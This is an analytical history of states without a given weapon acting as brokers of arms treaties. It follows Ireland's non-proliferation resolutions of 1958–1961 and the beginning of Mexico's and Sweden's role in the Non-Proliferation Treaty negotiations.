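# States without the technology as brokers of weapons and technology treaties

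## What a treaty broker does and what counts as possessing a technology

A broker of an arms treaty is a state that starts, convenes, drafts or mediates an agreement whose main burden falls on other states. Ireland, for example, brought the first resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons to the United Nations in the late 1950s, and Mexico and Sweden later worked on the text that became the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Canada convened the talks that led to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Norway did the same for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter smaller explosives over an area. In 2017 a coalition of states without nuclear weapons concluded a treaty that bans them. Austria has pressed for rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some governments of countries without a leading AI laboratory now seek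 a similar role in agreements on advanced AI.

Whether such a state can succeed depends partly on which job it takes on and partly on how fully it lacks the technology. A state is a possessor if it holds or produces the weapon a treaty would restrict, and a non-possessor if it does neither. Some of the brokers above fall between the two.

### From agenda to entry into force

An arms treaty starts when a government asks the UN General Assembly, or another standing body, to put international rules for a weapon on its agenda. If enough other governments agree, the body adopts a mandate, which fixes what the negotiators may discuss and whether the result is meant to be binding. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies how states make treaties, has no specific rules for either step. The forum's own procedure governs both, and a proposal can fail there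 before anyone has written a text.

Once a draft exists, the Vienna Convention applies. States first adopt the text, which fixes its wording. Under Article 9, adoption requires the consent of every state that took part in drawing up the text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign the treaty. If it also requires ratification, signing does not bind a state, but the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, as the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains. Under Article 18, that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. The state binds itself by ratifying. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* says the interval before ratification gives governments time to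 win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met.

These steps can happen years apart, and different numbers of states take them. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2010* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2010) records that 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008 and that 94 signed it in Oslo that December. It did not become law for the states that had ratified it until August 2010.

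A state without the weapon can act at each of these steps. Article 6 of the Vienna Convention recognises every state's capacity to conclude treaties, and Article 9 does not weight votes by armament, so a country with no mines has the same vote at a conference as the largest producer. Such a state can table the item, propose the mandate, write the draft, host the conference, vote for the text and ratify early. It cannot bind other states, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, which Article 35 requires in writing. However, Article 38 recognises that a treaty rule may in time bind outside states by becoming customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory.

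A treaty's condition for entry into force can also give particular states a veto at the last step, regardless of what happened at the earlier ones. Most multilateral treaties need a fixed number of ratifications, but the *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that some also require the consent of a certain category of states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union as well as forty other states.

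### Four tasks

"Brokering" covers four separate jobs, and a state may do one well without doing the others. Putting a problem on the agenda means persuading other governments that a weapon they regard as ordinary needs a treaty. Convening means providing a venue, money, and a chair for talks, and setting rules on who may attend and how they decide. Drafting means writing the text, especially the definitions, which determine which weapons the treaty leaves out. Mediating means looking for wording that governments in dispute can each accept.

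The political scientist Oran Young's distinction between structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership, in *Political Leadership and Regime Formation* (1991), helps show what resources each of a broker's jobs needs. A structural leader uses promises and threats to turn material power into bargaining leverage. An entrepreneurial leader uses negotiating skill to present the issues and put together deals that the parties would not have found alone. An intellectual leader supplies the ideas through which the parties come to understand the problem. Mediating and most of convening are entrepreneurial work, while agenda-setting and drafting depend more on ideas. A non-possessor usually can't provide structural leadership because it has no arsenal to trade away. Young had individual people in mind, so a treaty credited to a government may have been the work of one minister or ambassador.

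Entrepreneurial skill does not always make a difference, however. In *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, a rejoinder to Young, Moravcsik listed the entrepreneurial functions as initiatives, mediation and mobilisation. He argued that performing them gives someone influence only if governments are failing to reach an efficient bargain on their own and few people are able to perform these functions. He was writing about officials of international organisations, but the test also applies to states. If half a dozen other governments could and would have hosted the same conference, the host's identity explains little about the outcome.

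The standard account of agenda-setting is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describe a life cycle in which a norm emerges, spreads rapidly from state to state (a "cascade") and is finally taken for granted. Norm entrepreneurs drive the first stage. They call attention to an issue, or create one, by naming and dramatising it. One of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who campaigned for the protection of the wounded after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisational platform, and they need to convince a first group of states, the "norm leaders", which then try to persuade the rest. Campaigners can persuade a broker state's ministers, and its foreign ministry then becomes a platform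 for persuading others.

Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of the world's states have accepted the norm. For landmines, they date that point to May 1997, when 60 states supported a ban. They offer the threshold as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens, so the figure is of little use to a broker trying to predict success. They also mistakenly write that 124 states "ratified" the mine treaty in December 1997. States signed it that month, 122 of them at the Ottawa ceremony, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Land Mines*. The treaty entered into force in March 1999.

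Their notion of a critical state, one without which the norm's practical goal is compromised, matters more for brokers. By their definition, a state that neither produced nor used landmines was not critical to the mine ban, whereas Britain and France, both producers, may well have helped to set off the cascade when they backed the treaty in mid-1997. They say moral stature can also make a state critical, and cite South Africa under Nelson Mandela. If this is right, a non-possessor's signature does little to reduce the number of weapons, and the state is useful as a broker mostly because of the other states it brings in.

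### Bargain treaties, prohibition treaties and the rule of decision

How much a broker needs the possessors depends on the kind of treaty. A bargain treaty, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, works only if the main possessors join, so it has to give them reasons to. Much of the broker's work is therefore mediating between the possessors and other states. Willing states conclude a prohibition treaty without the main possessors, partly to discredit the weapon, so agenda-setting and convening matter more than they do in a bargain.

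The case for a prohibition treaty rests on stigma, which is hard to measure. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed mines in Korea, and argue that it would have had nothing to explain if no norm existed. They distinguish the existence of a norm from any change in behaviour, and behaviour can fall well short of the norm. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions*, a teaching unit with figures from 2024, lists sixteen states that still produce cluster munitions, none of which has joined the convention. It also reports that four states outside the convention (Estonia, Finland, Poland and Romania) had committed not to use the weapon beyond their own territory.

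The choice of forum affects which treaties are possible. Meetings of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a negotiating mandate as well as a final text. In November 2006, after thirty states had proposed negotiations on cluster munitions, CCW states failed to agree on a mandate for a binding instrument, and Norway announced that it would start talks elsewhere. A standalone process is a negotiation of this kind, held outside the established forum under rules that the convening states set.

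If a treaty text is adopted by consensus, the possessors in the room have agreed not to block it, which is a reasonable start for a bargain treaty. Critics of consensus sometimes overlook this advantage. But one unwilling government can hold up all the others, or weaken the text until it restricts very little. Under a two-thirds voting rule, non-possessors are numerous enough to adopt a strong text over the possessors' objections, but the possessors are then free not to join.

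Putting a treaty to a vote does not always overcome a veto. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the treaty cannot enter into force until forty-four named states ratify it, including India, which has not signed.

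### Possession as a scale

Possessing a weapon is a matter of degree. The main possessors are at one end, with forces that rely on the weapon. Minor possessors hold some of it but do not depend on it for their security. Umbrella states have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on an ally's for their defence, so they have a stake in the ally keeping them. Abstaining states could build the weapon but have chosen not to, and states at the other end have no capability to build it. This order is rough, because an abstaining state may have more of the relevant expertise than an umbrella state and less interest in keeping the weapon legal.

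Of all the brokers, Canada and Norway fit the phrase "lacking the technology" worst. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, Canada made an anti-personnel mine known as the "Elsie" until 1992 and stopped exporting mines in 1987, though it never used them. Its stockpile stood at about 90,000; the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention gives Canada's own later figure of 92,551 destroyed, and mentions live mines that the military uses for testing and training. In October 1996, Deseret News' *Canada Will Destroy Land Mine Stockpile* (1996) reported that critics were calling the government hypocritical for campaigning against mines while keeping its own, and that the defence minister had promised to destroy two-thirds at once and the rest when states agreed on a ban. Canada blew up its last operational stocks on 3 November 1997, a month before the signing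 ceremony, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Destroys Remaining Landmine Stocks* (1997).

Canada's stockpile was small by international standards, at less than one-seventieth the size of Italy's. Italy destroyed 7.1 million mines under the treaty and Turkmenistan destroyed 6.6 million, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019). Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, destroyed more than a million mines.

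Norway's position is harder to judge. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* puts its stockpile at 52,190 cluster munitions containing 3 million submunitions, the small explosives that each shell scatters. Norway finished destroying them in June 2010, a year and a half after it hosted the signing, so it possessed them throughout the negotiations it led. It told the other parties that it had never used or produced the weapon. "Used" must mean in combat here, since Mine Action Review's *Norway* describes a firing range in the mountains at Hjerkinn where test firing from 1986 to 2007 left ground that Norway had to clear.

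The seventeen joining states that had declared their stocks by 2010 reported at least 146 million submunitions, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, and Norway's 3 million would be about 2% of that. But King, Dullum and Østern's *M85* (2007), a study of how often one type of submunition fails to explode, states that cluster shells made up 40% of Norway's artillery ammunition. Norway therefore gave up a substantial part of its firepower, though "minor possessor" is probably still the right label because its security rests far more on its NATO allies than on its own artillery.

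| Broker | Weapon | Place on the scale | Holding at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Nuclear weapons | No capability | None |
| Mexico | Nuclear weapons | No capability | None |
| Sweden | Nuclear weapons | Able to build, abstaining | None, but had done weapons research |
| Canada | Anti-personnel mines | Minor possessor, former producer | About 90,000, until November 1997 |
| Norway | Cluster munitions | Minor possessor | 52,190, until June 2010 |
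| Austria, Costa Rica and others | Nuclear weapons (2017 ban) | No capability | None |
| Austria | Autonomous weapons | Depends on the definition | No agreed way to count |

The line between the last two rungs is partly a judgement. Austria is a rich industrial country and might have built a bomb with enough time and money, but it ranks among the states with no capability because it never had a weapons programme. A state's place also changes with the weapon. Canada and Norway were minor possessors of the weapons they campaigned against, but they are umbrella states for nuclear weapons. With advanced AI there is no stockpile to count, and a country's place depends on which level of capability an agreement would cover.

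A middle power is a state that has diplomatic and economic weight but is not a superpower. This is different from being a treaty broker, and a middle power may or may not possess the weapon in question. *Middlepowerism in the Post-Cold War Era* (Royds, 2000) treats Canada's middle-power role as a pattern of behaviour that offsets the country's dependence on the international system, and notes that Canada sought security in alliances while working through multilateral bodies.

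A broker's place on the scale affects what it can offer. A minor possessor can destroy its stock in public and ask others to follow. A state that could build the weapon can offer its restraint as part of a bargain, which gives it a little of the structural leverage that non-possessors otherwise lack. Ireland could do neither when it raised the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and had only a draft resolution and a vote in the General Assembly.

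## Ireland and the first resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons, 1958–1961

Ireland joined the United Nations in 1955, and its Minister for External Affairs, Frank Aiken, soon irritated the United States by proposing in 1957 that foreign forces pull back from central Europe and by backing a debate on who should represent China. In 1958 he turned to nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them, France was preparing to test one, and Aiken wanted no more states to acquire them. In *The Aiken Factor* (Wilson Center, 2024), the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll credits him with originating the idea of non-proliferation, although others were already uneasy about the spread of nuclear weapons, then known as the "Nth country" problem.

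Aiken began the campaign with a speech to the General Assembly on 19 September 1958. He assumed that the nuclear powers would not soon give up their weapons, but argued that states could still stop more countries from acquiring them while building up international law, or, in his words, "preserve a Pax Atomica while we build a Pax Mundi".

### The exchange Aiken proposed

The speech was received well enough that Aiken put specific proposals to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (Aiken, 1958) gives the text of his speech of 17 October. He submitted a short draft resolution to set up a commission that would study the spread of nuclear weapons and recommend measures a year later. He also proposed amendments to a resolution on nuclear tests sponsored by the United States and sixteen other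 states.

The amendments proposed that the powers supply no nuclear weapons to other states while negotiating on tests and during any test suspension that followed. In return, states that did not produce such weapons would not start. Aiken included the time limit to win more votes, but said openly that he wanted a permanent ban.

Frank Aiken, Ireland's Minister for External Affairs, argued that the danger from nuclear weapons grew faster than the number of states that owned them. The existing owners had large cities, much to lose, and opponents who could retaliate. As the technology became simpler and cheaper, he expected it to reach states with less to lose and local enemies to defeat, and eventually revolutionary groups. Great powers usually took sides in local wars, so one obsolete bomb used in a regional quarrel could, he said, start a world war. This was also his best reason for a small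 country to get involved, since staying out of the debate would not protect Ireland from such a war.

Aiken anticipated the main objections. He answered the complaint that he was dividing the world into nuclear "haves" and "have nots" by arguing that a state loses no sovereignty when it chooses not to exercise a right, just as it loses none by signing other treaties. He added that a country able to build the bomb would gain prestige by declining to do so. He told those who feared for their alliances that no nuclear power had yet found it necessary to put its weapons under an ally's control, and that states should agree on a rule beforehand in case one ever wanted to. He also argued that a test ban would not be enough, because a skilled state could build reliable weapons without testing and any state could receive them from another.

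He conceded most on verification, accepting that there was probably no sure way to detect a secret delivery. He relied instead on the supplier's interests. A supplier would give away some of its own power and risk exposure for little gain. This is a fair argument about transfers, but it gives no reason why a state would not secretly build its own bomb.

### NATO nuclear sharing and the vote of October 1958

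The Western objection came mostly from NATO's plans for nuclear sharing, which gave allies without nuclear weapons a part in using American ones. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had weakened European confidence in the American nuclear guarantee. That December NATO's heads of government decided to place stocks of warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. The United States kept custody of the warheads, as US law required. Later discussions produced a plan for a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet with NATO crews. A strict ban on giving nuclear weapons to other states might have prohibited some of these arrangements.

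In early October 1958 the US State Department called the Irish idea "potentially dangerous" and told its UN delegation to talk Aiken out of it, with British and French help. The department held that the United States had to keep the right to make nuclear weapons available to its allies without a general disarmament agreement in place. It also expected the Soviet Union to evade any such rule while the West obeyed it.

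On 24 October Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sent the delegation points to use with the Irish, most of them about verification and general disarmament. The telegram (US State Department, 1958) also gave a reason that diplomats could not use in public, which was that the stockpile programme would expose the United States to the charge of spreading nuclear weapons itself.

It is unclear how much the verification argument mattered. In the summer of 1959, the US State Department told the Irish embassy that the lack of verification was perhaps the most important reason for rejecting the proposal. In November 1960, the US State Department (1960) mentioned the same problem to its own mission at NATO but called it "not major point".

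Aiken saw how wide the opposition was and withdrew his draft. On 31 October 1958 he asked for a roll-call vote on only its second paragraph, which recognised that more nuclear-armed states would increase tension and make disarmament harder. The paragraph passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted for it and Western-aligned states abstained.

He defended the withdrawal the following May in the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, in an exchange printed in the Oireachtas' *Nuclear Disarmament* (1959). He said that the vote had achieved his main purpose and that it would have been wrong to divide states over the arrangements for a study. He added that a new Disarmament Commission could take up the proposals, and that many governments had not had time to study them and might have voted against them, making a later agreement harder. That last reason was probably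 the best of the four. More states had abstained than had voted in favour, so the endorsement was weak, but no government had committed itself against the principle.

Aiken told Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, that the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, was glad Aiken had not forced a vote on the whole text. Lodge's report, the US Mission to the United Nations' *Disarmament*, also gives Aiken's reasons for expecting Soviet support. Aiken believed the Soviet leaders did not want China to have the bomb and were "terrified" that West Germany might get it. A treaty would, in his view, remove their fear of a West German bomb and give them an excuse to refuse their own allies. Lodge thought the proposal hard to oppose in public, called it a "real bell ringer", and suggested inviting Aiken to Washington, where officials might influence him.

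### Resolutions 1380 and 1576

The Irish mission began preparing earlier for the 1959 session. Its head, Frederick Boland, consulted the UN Secretariat and the Eastern bloc, and worked with the deputy head of the American mission on a text the United States could tolerate. The draft of August 1959 no longer mentioned "supplying" weapons. It proposed an agreement under which nuclear powers would refrain from "handing over the control" of them and other states would refrain from making them. If an American unit kept custody of a warhead in West Germany, the United States could say that it had not handed over control.

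American diplomats in Dublin still objected that the proposal equated the United States with the Soviet Union and would help Soviet propaganda. The embassy's despatch, *Irish Draft Resolution on Nuclear Club* (US State Department, 1959), reports that Aiken was annoyed. He pointed to his own speeches against Soviet actions in Hungary, and said the Americans gave Soviet propagandists so many opportunities that they did not need one from Ireland. He added that no inspection system could be perfect, and that both sides were using the demand for a perfect one as an excuse.

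Aiken was more careful about NATO itself. When the United States signed agreements that summer to share nuclear information with some of its allies, he considered a formal protest. Eoin MacWhite, an official in his department, advised him that a strong denunciation would do harm and that the agreements covered only training, and Aiken dropped the idea.

In October 1959 the United States decided to vote for the Irish text. Lodge told Aiken that it would do so because the resolution only referred the question to a ten-nation disarmament committee for study. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Irish Disarmament Resolution* (1959) records that Aiken was "greatly pleased". The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 1380 on 20 November without a dissenting vote.

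The 1960 draft went further. It called on nuclear powers, as a "temporary and voluntary measure" until states could negotiate a permanent agreement, not to give up control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them. It called on other states not to make or acquire such weapons. This time the United States decided to abstain. The State Department admitted to its NATO mission that the word "control" left room for sharing, but it called the distinction "artificial" and did not want to rely on it later if NATO expanded the stockpile. It also objected to an implied moral commitment with no time limit.

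Britain had been ready to vote in favour because of that same distinction. American diplomats pressed the allies to abstain together, and the British changed their minds. A telegram from the US State Department (1960) gives their main reason as fear that divided NATO votes would look like a split in policy. Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco co-sponsored the resolution, and on 20 December 1960 the Assembly adopted it as Resolution 1576 by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions. Aiken now had a large majority, but it did not include all the states that would have to give something up under the rule.

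### Objections at home

Aiken's critics in Ireland had questioned since 1957 whether the country should involve itself in such matters. In a Dáil debate in July 1959, opposition deputies from Fine Gael attacked his conduct at the UN. According to O'Driscoll's account for the Wilson Center, they argued that Ireland was a tiny country with no nuclear industry and no wish for nuclear weapons, so it should leave the subject to the great powers and avoid offending its friends, above all the United States. The new Taoiseach (prime minister), Seán Lemass, took the unusual step of joining a foreign affairs debate to defend his minister, and said that Ireland could contribute to peace and order.

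The more searching criticism came from inside the cabinet, where Seán MacEntee, the deputy prime minister and Minister for Health, wanted the government to drop the proposal. In *Nuclear Weapons*, a statement of 5 January, MacEntee (1961) argued that the proposal was unjust in principle because it split UN members into two classes and denied one a right that the other already used. Rich and powerful states would keep their bombs and weaker ones could never have any, which he thought amounted to accepting that "might is right".

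MacEntee also rejected the claim that new nuclear states would be less responsible than existing ones. He argued that nuclear weapons were expensive and required great technical skill, so only advanced countries were likely to have them, and he thought the Netherlands or Sweden less likely to use a bomb than Russia or the United States. He also argued that no one could stop a great power from arming its allies. He believed the resolution had won so many votes because states expected nothing to come of it. He noted who had abstained and that no European state had co-sponsored it, and he called the proposal a "gimmick" of dwindling use.

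O'Driscoll reports that Aiken was "relatively unperturbed", having met these criticisms before. He repeated his 1958 reply on equality, that states would be giving up a right voluntarily. This reply was weak because the exchange still required much more of one side than of the other, and the inequality MacEntee described remained in the 1968 treaty. Aiken's case about future owners was stronger. Doyle (2026), in *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an official Irish commentary, lists Pakistan and North Korea among the states that have since acquired the bomb, and neither is the rich and orderly newcomer MacEntee pictured. MacEntee also misjudged the great powers' interest, as the next eleven months showed.

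### The resolution of 1961

John F. Kennedy, who had published an article on arms control during his campaign, became president two weeks after MacEntee wrote. In March 1961 Aiken's Department of External Affairs sent Irish missions *Arms Control* (1961), a commentary on the article. Aiken hoped that the United States would lead the other nuclear powers in a declaration accepting the terms of Resolution 1576. He also urged leaders to tell the public plainly that the nuclear powers were unlikely to give up their weapons.

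In August he went further and asked for a treaty. The preliminary draft that his department gave to the American embassy (US State Department, *Irish Item on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons*, 1961) dropped the temporary and voluntary measures. The four nuclear powers would seek an agreement in which they undertook "not to give" nuclear weapons to other states, and the other states undertook not to accept or make them.

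British officials thought this much more dangerous than the 1960 text, because "give" might cover NATO's existing arrangements. They wanted Ireland to return to its earlier wording. In September the US State Department (1961) replied that it could support the resolution if "not to relinquish control over" replaced "not to give" and if Britain and France were also prepared to support it. Less than a year earlier, the department had dismissed the distinction between control and possession as artificial.

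The United States now had to persuade the allies it had recently told to abstain. A telegram to the US State Department (1961) describes a meeting of NATO's council on 11 October, at which the Belgian representative pointed out that the resolution would also bind the allies without nuclear weapons, since they would undertake not to "accept" any. NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, and the Dutch representative agreed. American officials considered announcing that the resolution did not affect multinational forces. Adlai Stevenson, by then ambassador to the UN, warned the US State Department (1961) that such a statement could lead to accusations that the United States was misleading the world.

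At the council's meeting of 25 October, every ally that had no nuclear weapons of its own but whose forces could deliver them rejected the text as it stood. The report to the US State Department (1961) shows that nearly all the allies would vote in favour with one small change, under which the non-nuclear states would undertake only not to accept *control* of nuclear weapons. France and Portugal still meant to abstain. Britain agreed to take the amendment to the Irish.

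Seán Ronan, an official Aiken had brought from Dublin to work on the resolution, was meanwhile negotiating with delegations in New York. According to a telegram to the US State Department (1961), he told the Americans on 13 November that the disputed word would be "possession", and they warned him that this would cause difficulties. The final text uses "control" in the commitments of both the nuclear and the non-nuclear states.

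| Text | States with nuclear weapons | States without them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals of October 1958 | Supply none to others during test talks or a test suspension | Start no production in the same period | One paragraph on the danger passes 37–0, with 44 abstentions |
| Resolution 1380, November 1959 | Study an agreement not to hand over control | Study an agreement not to manufacture | No votes against |
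| Resolution 1576, December 1960 | Temporary, voluntary restraint on giving up control or manufacturing information | Temporary, voluntary restraint on making or acquiring | 68–0, with 26 abstentions |
| Draft of August 1961 | Treaty undertaking not to give | Treaty undertaking not to accept or make | Britain and the United States ask for changes |
| Resolution 1665, December 1961 | Treaty undertaking not to relinquish control or pass on manufacturing information | Treaty undertaking not to make or acquire control | Acclamation |

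Ronan's report to Dublin, *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1961), describes the other compromises. To accommodate the Soviet Union, the Irish moved the mention of inspection from the operative part of the text to the preamble. They also declined to co-sponsor a Swedish draft on the conditions under which non-nuclear states might refuse to have an ally's weapons on their territory, because they felt they could not ask countries to turn down such help.

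The Swedish text passed in committee by 57 votes to 12, with 32 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands voted against it. All of them except France supported the Irish text that same session, or at least did not oppose it. They treated the two texts differently because the Swedish draft directly raised the stationing of nuclear weapons and the Irish one left it out. The Soviet bloc noticed the omission. Ukraine's foreign minister complained about it in the debate but still supported the resolution.

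Only France still had to be persuaded. Its delegation admired the initiative but would abstain if the draft came to a vote. The Irish suggested adopting it by acclamation so that France would not have to record a position, and the French reluctantly agreed. As arranged, Víctor Belaúnde of Peru, a former president of the Assembly, proposed that the committee approve the draft unanimously without a vote. Nobody objected, and on 4 December 1961 the full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 1665, also unanimously and without a vote. The Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union voted for it, but according to Ronan neither cast a vote.

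Adopting Resolution 1665 by acclamation mattered because an Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation, and its authority depends largely on who accepts it. The 26 governments that abstained in 1960 could say they had never agreed to the principle, but after the acclamation no nuclear power could easily say so. American, British and Soviet negotiators all took the resolution as their starting point in the later treaty talks. But acclamation also meant that no state had to explain how it understood "control".

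### Leaving the details to the nuclear powers

In the 1961 debate Aiken suggested that experts from the nuclear powers draft the treaty, which those powers would sign before other states joined. The Department of External Affairs had given the reason in March, when it said that nobody without a great power's information, skills and responsibilities could define arms control measures "in any detail". Aiken agreed with his Fine Gael critics that a country like Ireland lacked the knowledge to settle the technical terms, but he thought it could say what the agreement should achieve without that knowledge.

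The question went to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), which began work in Geneva in 1962 with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairs. Ireland kept out of its detailed discussions. O'Driscoll explains that Irish officials thought the committee and the nuclear powers should settle the provisions because they had the knowledge of nuclear energy and an interest in it. But Ireland, unlike Mexico and Sweden, was not a member of the committee, so it had less opportunity to take part than this explanation suggests.

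The Irish government could still have pressed for another forum. In July 1964 the Organisation of African Unity called for an international conference to conclude an agreement. *Non-Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (1964), a cabinet memorandum from that November in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, stated a preference for leaving the initiative with the nuclear powers and the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC). When India asked Ireland to join it in putting the subject back on the UN General Assembly's agenda, Ireland declined because India had not shown it the draft.

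The word "control" had made agreement on the Irish resolution, Resolution 1665, possible in 1961, but it later held up a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Americans and British maintained that they could set up the Multilateral Force without violating the resolution. Soviet negotiators said that the force was incompatible with a treaty, and Polish and Romanian representatives wanted an interpretation of the resolution. Ireland was the obvious country to provide one. Aiken thought the terms clear enough but did not want to be drawn into the argument, since the force was only a proposal and American law still gave the president control of the weapons. He wanted an immediate treaty along the lines of Resolution 1665.

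His restraint protected the consensus but did little to speed up the talks. The ENDC made no real progress on the agreement in 1962 and 1963, according to the memorandum, and China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964.

### Irish initiative and American support

The official Irish account presents the country as the treaty's originator. *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, says that Aiken was invited to sign first, in 1968, to honour Ireland's pioneering role. There is good evidence for much of this claim. The exchange Ireland proposed in 1958 is recognisably the one in the treaty, and Aiken raised the subject again every year. According to the 1964 memorandum, the British prime minister, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, said during that year's election campaign that Britain and the United States had outlined a treaty, and the State Department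 confirmed that they had based it on the Irish resolution.

The idea was only partly Irish. India's delegate reminded the First Committee in 1961 that Krishna Menon had raised the issue of nuclear weapons spreading in 1956, and American law already forbade the transfer of warheads to other countries. Aiken's contribution was to separate the problem from general disarmament, which the powers had made a condition for solving it, and to propose obligations for both states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

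A more sceptical reading is that Ireland succeeded only once the United States wanted it to. With American backing, the allies who had abstained in 1960 dropped their resistance within weeks, and O'Driscoll himself writes that the political will to overcome it emerged only under Kennedy. Yet the Kennedy administration had changed American policy only narrowly, mainly by deciding that it could accept the word "control". The Eisenhower administration had already shared Aiken's aim and voted for his text in 1959, and Kennedy's gave it no great priority. In October 1961, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* (Rusk, 1961) listed the Irish text among "other minor resolutions".

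That word had been in the Irish drafts since 1959, perhaps as a result of Boland's talks with the American mission. When the United States was ready, Ireland had a text that two Assemblies had already approved and that the Soviet bloc could support. The United States could have proposed similar language, since its disarmament plan of September 1961 contained some, but the Soviet Union would probably have found an American draft harder to accept. Sweden, the other non-nuclear state with a draft that year, could not get the main Western powers to vote for it. By Moravcsik's test for entrepreneurs, Ireland probably made a difference, though more to the form and timing of the agreement than to whether the superpowers would ever seek one.

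Aiken's critical insight, according to O'Driscoll, was that only the nuclear powers could create a global agreement and that it was in their interest to do so. In April 1968, when other governments wanted more time to improve the treaty's terms, Aiken opposed the delay because the superpowers had already agreed.

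## Mexico and Sweden in the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1962–1968

The draft treaty that Aiken did not want to delay in April 1968 came from the ENDC, the disarmament committee in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union had formed it by adding eight states from outside their alliances, including Mexico and Sweden, to an earlier group of ten. The Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* credits Mexican diplomats with a crucial part in building consensus among the eighteen delegations. This is fair for several of the treaty's articles but too generous for its central prohibitions, which the superpowers settled between themselves.

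### The superpowers' draft

Plans for NATO's Multilateral Force held up the talks until late 1966. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980) dates the turning point to 10 October 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson indicated to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States no longer insisted on leaving room for a shared nuclear force. Shaker sat on Egypt's delegation to the ENDC, but he relied on American testimony and press reports for the private talks. After that meeting the co-chairmen worked out the main articles between themselves, and American diplomats cleared them with NATO before the rest of the committee had a text to discuss.

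On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union tabled separate but identical drafts, apparently because the Soviet Union wanted to appear as an equal sponsor. Articles I and II made the exchange of promises in the Irish resolution of 1961 binding. Article III, on inspection, was blank. Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, already inspected its own members, but the Soviet Union regarded this as self-inspection and wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect them instead. After the American and Soviet co-chairmen supplied the text of Article III in January 1968, they still refused every change other delegations proposed to these three articles.

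The superpowers could not be so firm about the rest of the treaty, because its main burden fell on states that had not written it and could refuse to sign. In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as fifteen countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents. A treaty joined only by the superpowers and their closest allies would have left most of the countries that worried them free to build a bomb.

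American officials knew that these countries were reluctant to join because of what Henry Owen, head of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, called in April 1967 their "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) traces the treaty's disarmament article to this fear, which extended beyond non-aligned states. In May 1967 Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told American negotiators that it would be hard to persuade non-nuclear countries to join unless the treaty committed the nuclear powers to disarm eventually.

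Owen suggested only stronger language in the preamble, which states a treaty's purposes but imposes no separate duty, and a study of old American disarmament proposals. Five months later the government had moved no further. In *Current NPT Issues*, a September 1967 memorandum to the Secretary of State, the acting director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still wanted to keep disarmament in the preamble. He thought an operative article, one that binds the parties, would raise the problem of verification and be "non-negotiable". Mexico had already presented such an article in Geneva when he signed the memorandum.

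### Mexico's four proposals

Mexico had no nuclear weapons programme, but it had just led the negotiation of another nuclear treaty. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it took up the idea of a zone without nuclear weapons in Latin America, and its diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the talks. The resulting Treaty of Tlatelolco, opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from its members' territory. In a separate protocol, the nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use such weapons against those members. The United States signed that protocol in April 1968, but the Soviet Union did not sign it until the late 1970s.

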